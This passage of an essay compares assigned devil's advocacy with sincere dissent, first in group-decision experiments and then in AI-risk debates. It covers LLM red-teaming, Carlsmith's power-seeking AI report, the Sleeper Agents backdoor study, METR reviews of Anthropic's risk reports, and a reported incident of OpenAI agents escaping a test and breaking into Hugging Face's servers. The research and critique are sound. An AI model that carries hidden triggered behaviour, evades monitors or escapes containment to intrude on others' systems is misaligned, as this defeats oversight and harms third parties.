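Stone and colleagues also sorted people by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinctions and connections they make when thinking about a problem. Groups of low-complexity members using devil's advocacy made worse recommendations than the other groups and shared the work less equally. They may have struggled because a devil's advocate criticizes a plan and leaves the group to find a better one. But with 25 groups across four conditions, each condition had only about six, so one or two unusual groups could change the result.

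Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) covers 52 studies since Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students, whereas the field studies involved practising managers, with leaders present. Either difference could have affected the results. But I would not treat the field studies as a rebuttal of the experiments, because a company that tries dialectical inquiry and likes the result usually has no way to compare it with what would have happened otherwise.

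### Nemeth's comparison with sincere dissenters

In two studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth focused on whether critics believed their own criticism, a question these experiments had not addressed.

In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown had people consider how much compensation an injured person should receive. Some participants faced a dissenter who appeared to hold a minority view sincerely. Others heard the same arguments from someone the experimenters had openly asked to play devil's advocate. Participants who heard the role-player mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held, which Nemeth calls cognitive bolstering. The sincere dissenter prompted more thinking in new directions.

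Because the arguments were identical, their content can't explain the difference. But participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, which may have weakened the effect. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore tested three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. They also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, which is closer to what an organisation wants than a count of thoughts. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

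The third advocate believed the objection, and everyone knew it. This person differed from an authentic dissenter only in having been asked to speak. Belief alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make a critic effective, and the assignment itself may weaken the critic's effect, much as the label did for George Ball.

Nemeth later wrote a book on the subject, *In Defense of Troublemakers*. When Schlitz interviewed her about it for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she gave two reasons why role-play falls short. You can't really argue with someone who is pretending, since nothing you say could change that person's mind. And discovering that someone truly disagrees with you jolts you into reexamining the question. The bolstering result suggests another possible reason, that people who have heard a devil's advocate feel they have already considered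 the other side.

Nemeth thinks a dissenter, even a mistaken one, frees other people to think for themselves. She does not claim that sincere dissenters usually win, and told Schlitz that a jury's verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90 percent of the time.

However, better individual thinking might not produce better group decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) points out that encountering a contrary opinion on one's own may differ from arguing about it in a group, and that more creative solutions aren't always better.

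### Groups that really disagree

German psychologists also compared role-played and authentic dissent in groups. They asked people privately what they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed, rather than hiring an actor to dissent.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They wanted to reduce the common tendency of groups to look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent the bias, partly because it made the groups less confident. The participants were working adults, so Nemeth's conclusion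 doesn't rest only on students.

The 2006 experiment tested whether disagreement improves the decision itself. It used a "hidden profile", a problem in which group members can find the best answer only by pooling what they know. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know Brown's four strengths. Adams has six strengths, but each person knows a different two. Everyone arrives preferring Brown, four to two, although their combined information favors Adams, six to four.

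Groups are bad at combining information that is scattered among their members. In Stasser and Titus's original 1985 experiment, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when it was divided among them. People settle quickly on what most of them already prefer and keep repeating facts that everyone knows.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem of this type with four candidates. Groups that agreed at the start hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members sincerely disagreed did significantly better, even when every member began with a wrong choice, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate. They did better mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively.

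Disagreement hasn't always helped groups find the answer. In an earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups that were meant to disagree found it 12 percent of the time, against 24 percent for groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the earlier method didn't reliably produce the intended disagreement. Their own experiment is the better test because it controlled the members' starting preferences more closely.

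Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, combined the two kinds of dissent. Three-person groups made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation of commitment, which means sticking with a losing course or putting more into it, fell when group members had started with different preferences and the group also used a devil's advocate.

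Here the advocate helped a group whose members already disagreed, which fits poorly with the usual advice to appoint one when everyone agrees. Perhaps the role made a real dissenter feel free to keep talking, or made the others listen for longer. Less escalation of commitment isn't always better, though, since a project that has lost money may still be worth finishing.

### How the two sets of results fit together

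Most of the management experiments compare an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth and the German researchers also compare an assigned critic with real disagreement. The two sets of results are compatible, because an assigned critic can be better than none and worse than a sincere one.

The studies also measured different things. Schweiger's judges rated finished plans, whereas Nemeth's first study looked at the direction of people's thoughts. A planner who responds to a devil's advocate by bolstering the plan with more reasons for it may also fix some of its flaws. Besides adding a critic, the management experiments had people write down their assumptions and follow a fixed sequence of steps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that this structure might account for some of the improvement.

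A fair argument for assigning a critic is that a manager can't order someone to disagree sincerely, and sometimes nobody in the group does. But often someone disagrees and stays silent, as Schlesinger did. The German experimenters found their dissenters by asking people what they thought before the discussion began. A manager can do the same with little effort before deciding whether to appoint a critic.

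If everyone agrees, a more demanding form of role-play may help. Nemeth praised an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and have to answer questions about it. She called this about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. It is still devil's advocacy, because the writers have just decided to buy the stock. Her approval suggests that effort and questioning can make up for some of the missing conviction, though she was describing one firm's practice, not an experiment.

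Laboratory experiments may also overestimate or underestimate how effective both kinds of critic are. Most experimental groups meet briefly, have little at stake and never see each other again. A sincere dissenter at work may later be denied a promotion for it, which an experiment lasting an hour or two doesn't capture. Someone who regularly plays devil's advocate may also become predictable, as Zenko warned about red teams.

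### Language models as devil's advocates

Researchers have begun to use language models as devil's advocates because dissent can't harm a model's career. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played this role in groups that included a junior member. One junior participant felt less alone, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Juniors' psychological safety, their sense that they could speak without suffering for it, rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Another participant admitted ignoring the model more as the discussion went on.

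*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two designs. In one, a language model posted its own counterarguments, which slowed the group's rush to agreement and prompted people to reflect. In the other, junior members could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted among its own counterarguments so that nobody could be sure where an objection came from.

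The second design is a clever response to the problem Nemeth found, because any objection might come from a colleague who means it. But senior members often discounted whatever the model posted, and juniors felt that the reworded points were less their own. Posting a sincere objection through the model protects the junior member who raised it, but it can also give senior members an excuse to ignore it.

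Two larger experiments used hidden profiles, with models that did more than argue. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups choosing a city for a sporting event. Groups had a human facilitator, OpenAI's GPT-4o as facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, or no help. Facilitation had no significant effect on the final choice. Much stronger models have come out since, but the human facilitators didn't improve the decisions either, so a stronger model may not be enough. The facilitators were also meant to draw out information, not to oppose the group's choice.

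The results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) were more encouraging. 138 three-person groups chose a job candidate, either without help or with a model that wrote to members privately or to the whole group. The researchers conclude that the model can improve group decisions. But it also summarised the discussion and nudged quiet members, so its objections as devil's advocate may have contributed a lot or very little. Measuring their effect separately would require some groups in which the model only objects, and others in which a person who really disagrees does the objecting.

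## Assigned and commissioned criticism in debates about AI risk

### Two meanings of red-teaming

A military red team may challenge a plan or play the enemy. Computer security specialists mainly adopted the role of the enemy. Companies paid them to break into company systems so that weaknesses could be repaired before criminals found them. AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security and now use it to mean testing an AI system by trying to make it produce harmful or unintended behaviour.

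Two papers from 2022 helped establish this usage. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Ethan Perez and colleagues, working with the AI company DeepMind, had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to find tens of thousands of offensive replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used paid workers instead and published nearly 39,000 of the workers' attempts. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and required developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the term has kept this meaning.

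People still use the term "red-teaming" loosely. Michael Feffer and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that exercises called red-teaming differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has shrunk to a search for flaws in models.

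Finding faults in a model doesn't test the argument that the model is safe, or that building it is a good idea, so someone also has to criticize the reasoning. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage and because monitors would catch it if it tried. Testers who spend a month provoking the model may learn something about the first claim. They probably won't ask whether the monitors would notice a patient attempt, whether the two claims together are enough, or whether either claim will hold for the next model.

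The tester's sincerity also matters less. A tester's job is to find faults, and a harmful answer is harmful whatever the tester thinks of the model. Arguments about future AI can rarely be checked this way, so people have more reason to care whether the critic believes the criticism.

### Yudkowsky's case against devil's advocacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, distrusts devil's advocacy. He explained why in "Against Devil's Advocacy", a June 2008 essay on the blog Overcoming Bias.

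Yudkowsky begins with the philosopher Michael Ruse, who had argued in a public discussion for a position he didn't hold, which annoyed the biologist Richard Dawkins. Ruse attributed the annoyance to Dawkins's moral rigidity, but Yudkowsky sides with Dawkins.

1. As a child he heard of a hypothesis that is hard to disprove but has nothing in its favour: somewhere in the asteroid belt there is a chocolate cake. He asked himself for an argument that it was true, and got one at once. The cake is a famous example of a silly hypothesis, so if anyone ever invents a time machine, a prankster will take a cake back and put it there.
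2. He concluded, in a line that the blog post *Rationalizing Versus Reasoning* (2008) quotes, that "my mind could, if asked, invent arguments for anything".
3. A method that can produce an argument for any conclusion gives no information about which conclusion is true. Real thinking can force you to an answer you dislike.
4. Playing devil's advocate may help a student who has never looked for arguments on both sides. A more practised thinker will steer away from the objections that are truly worrying, produce some others, and feel that he has done his duty.
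5. Someone with a real doubt doesn't need the game, because he can investigate the other view as something that might be true. Someone with no doubt won't get one by pretending.

Yudkowsky uses himself as an example. He could argue for many different arrival dates for superhuman AI because he didn't know when it would arrive, but he couldn't argue well that no mind can be much stronger than a human one. He wrote that anyone who wanted to hear that case should find someone who believes it.

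The best reply came within days from a philosophy blogger, who pointed out that devil's advocacy is a social practice in which everybody involved knows the advocate must bring plausible arguments. The argument for the cake would fail at the first question from the other side. The promoter of the faith could likewise argue against any candidate without endangering the result, because he didn't judge the cause. A reader on the forum LessWrong later pointed out that Yudkowsky takes his failure to argue for a view as a reason to reject it, but can't know that he has failed until he has honestly tried.

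I think the reply answers the third step but not the fourth. A second person can reject the advocate's bad arguments but can't supply the good one that the advocate avoided. Nemeth's finding that role-played dissent mostly prompts people to think of more support for their own view also fits the fourth step, although she studied people listening to an advocate and Yudkowsky was writing about being one. His advice to find a believer is practical only if believers exist and will talk, as they do on AI risk.

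### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would take power from humanity for good. He split the question into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

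1. People can build AI systems that plan, act strategically and outperform humans at important tasks, at a feasible cost (65 percent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
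5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 percent).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 percent.

Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders for written reviews. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects twelve of them, two anonymous. An economist wrote another but declined to have it published in that form. These critics were sincere, since Open Philanthropy had asked for their own opinions. It also chose people with views on both sides of Carlsmith's, which the organisers of Team B had failed to do with the CIA's. Carlsmith had no formal duty to answer the reviews, but he published responses to some of their points.

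The estimates below are a selection.

| | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, economics researcher | 0.5% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% |
| Neel Nanda, AI researcher | 9% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 65% |
| Nate Soares, AI safety researcher | more than 77% |

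Soares's figure is nearly four million times Thorstad's. Part of the spread comes from multiplying six probabilities, which magnifies moderate differences at each step. A reader who puts every step at 60 percent gets just under 5 percent overall, and one who puts every step at 90 percent gets 53 percent. Multiplication does not fully explain Thorstad's figure, because he also thought Carlsmith had given too little support to the central idea that capable planning systems would tend to seek power.

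Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well reasoned but considered its 5 percent estimate far too low. He objected in part to the six steps themselves, because a chain of conditions suggests that everything has to go wrong in order. Soares thought disaster could arrive by many routes and that a good outcome required a chain of successes. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made the related complaint that Carlsmith should ask how likely humanity was to reach a position where catastrophe had become extremely unlikely, rather than how it might fall into catastrophe. People may answer the two questions differently even though both concern the same future.

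The strongest criticism of the 5 percent figure came from people who thought the warning too mild. A devil's advocate would have had trouble producing this criticism, because an appointee told to attack the figure would have had to choose whether to call it too high or too low. Most would have called it too high, since opposing a warning normally means arguing that the danger is exaggerated.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. It is unclear whether the reviewers prompted the change, because some had argued for a higher estimate and others for a lower one, and AI had advanced quickly in the meantime. The reviews are better evidence of where informed people disagreed than of who was right. No one was appointed to judge the arguments, so readers had to weigh the twelve reviews for themselves. Open Philanthropy later paid for a similar survey of superforecasters,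 people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, which added more estimates but also had no judge.

### Prizes for criticism

The next year, supporters of effective altruism offered money for criticism of the whole movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many give high priority to reducing risk from AI. Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, set aside $100,000 for critical work on the movement's theory or practice, with a deadline of 1 September. They accepted anything from fact-checking to philosophical critiques. In the end they gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries.

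Entrants chose their own targets, so most were presumably sincere, though a prize also attracts people who can write a good objection without caring much about it. Nobody had to respond to the entrants' criticisms. One early commenter on *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (2022) expected the main difficulty to be getting high-quality criticism without also encouraging low-quality criticism.

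The more serious objection was that funders pay for criticism they already find agreeable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in July 2022 that the contest's terms took the movement's basic outlook for granted, so an entry that rejected it could hardly do well. The top prizes give this some support. One winner, Alex Bates, examined how the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates cost-effectiveness. Another, Jennifer Lin, reviewed an Open Philanthropy forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Both did careful work on methods the movement already used, without asking whether the movement should exist.

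The organisers had an answer in their announcement, which invited philosophical critiques and challenges to the movement's values as well as its calculations. Open Philanthropy gave a fuller answer after its own 2023 contest for essays on AI. It explained that its judges could reward an essay without finding it wholly persuasive, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. The results are a stronger defence than the explanation, because Open Philanthropy was worried about AI and gave both first prizes to essays that offered reasons to worry less. One argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI soon, and the other disputed a popular reason for thinking AI's abilities would suddenly outpace its good behaviour.

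The 2022 contest did badly on a harder test, which was criticism of the people paying for it. One entry warned about conflicts of interest in a movement that took so much of its money from a few sources, and discussed the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. It does not seem to have won a prize, although someone who later compiled a list of valuable entries included it after some hesitation. The contest's money reportedly came from Bankman-Fried's company FTX, which collapsed that November, and he was later convicted of fraud. Although nobody could fairly expect an essay contest to uncover a fraud, the entry's general point was right, and no one with power over the money had to reply to it.

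Other effects are hard to trace. GiveWell opened its own paid contest for critics that September, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

### Critics of "AI 2027"

In April 2025 two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. The group had asked more than a hundred people for comments on drafts, and on publication it invited readers to argue with the scenario and promised prizes for the best alternatives.

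The most damaging critique, in June, came from a physicist who writes under a pseudonym. He went through the code behind the forecast. One version of the model tracked the length of software tasks that AI could complete and assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the next take 0.9*T*, 0.81*T* and so on, and the sum of the whole infinite series is

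*T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*.

If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI would complete every possible doubling in under four years, however short the tasks it could do at the start. The result therefore depended mostly on the assumption about acceleration and very little on the evidence about current systems. He also found that a graph the forecasters had shared to illustrate the model didn't match the model they had run.

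Lifland replied at length. He accepted some of the errors, including the one about the graph, and corrected the published account, but he held that accelerating progress was a reasonable assumption and that the forecast never depended on the model alone. The project published a new model that December. This is probably the clearest case here of criticism changing something. The critic was sincere and nobody had appointed him. The forecasters replied because they had invited criticism and would have looked bad if they had ignored it. It also helped that the critic could point to a line of code. He and Lifland still disagreed about whether progress would accelerate, which could not be settled by checking the code.

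### Who checks a laboratory's safety claims

Ignoring a good critic can do more harm at an AI company than in forecasting, because the company may release a dangerous model. In January 2024 Anthropic announced an alignment stress-testing team, led by Evan Hubinger, to find ways the company's own safety methods could fail. In the team's first major study, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, then put them through standard safety training. The hidden behaviour often survived. The study tested the claim that safety training would remove such behaviour, which makes it closer to the older sense of red-teaming than a search for bad answers is.

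Hubinger also worked with Daniel Ziegler on an internal review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible, and Anthropic published the review with it. Like the promoter of the faith, the reviewers were assigned to look for weaknesses but could say what they really thought. They also worked for the company whose claims they were judging.

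The other review came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change its public report to match. This comes close to the church's old rule that the candidate's side had to answer objections.

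METR next reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because they had much confidence in Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

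A reader who saw only the verdict would take this for an endorsement. It matters which reason is correct, because an argument that relies on the models' weakness will stop holding as they become more capable. Testing only the models could have left that problem unaddressed.

The three reviewers were commissioned and apparently sincere. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part, but it made no cuts, and METR changed no conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents the company's case as a series of numbered claims, which gives critics specific points to challenge. The company also included a review by Claude. I don't know how to tell whether a model's objections to a report about its own safety are assigned or sincere.

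Anthropic has since given METR more access. In October it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as its own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report. Under the arrangement, Anthropic could not veto their published analysis, but it could remove confidential information. It redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publication could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose the cuts. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly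 crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic has a real commercial reason for the cuts, but they leave outsiders without most of the evidence they would need to judge this objection.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that the arrangement can't work. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with them, in ways that could disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. The published reviews weaken the charge about social ties, since reviewers who wanted to please their friends would be unlikely to have written them. They don't answer the charge about authority, because METR can say that an argument fails but can't stop a model.

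Critics without access sometimes get an answer too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for a living, listed nine ways in which Anthropic's conduct seemed to contradict its stated concern for safety. Calvin's criticisms were sincere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had no obligation to respond but replied in detail, defending the company's conduct in six cases and conceding that the other three "could have been handled better".

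### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outsider like Calvin can't lose his job for objecting to Anthropic. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They and the company disagree about why.

OpenAI has said that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, as CBS News reported on 1 October in *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The same day, Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation. Eight days later, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns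 or speaking out".

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the researchers' side. Korbak said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

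Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have a fair rule about confidential material, and a sincere critic may break it. The company may also enforce the rule more strictly against people whose objections are unwelcome. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

The letter also raised the worry that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made its staff less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three employees. Korbak's work already included speaking to an outside evaluator whom the company had invited, which is about as much permission as an employee can expect. Colleagues who don't know what he did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by describing the breach in general terms, without the sensitive details.
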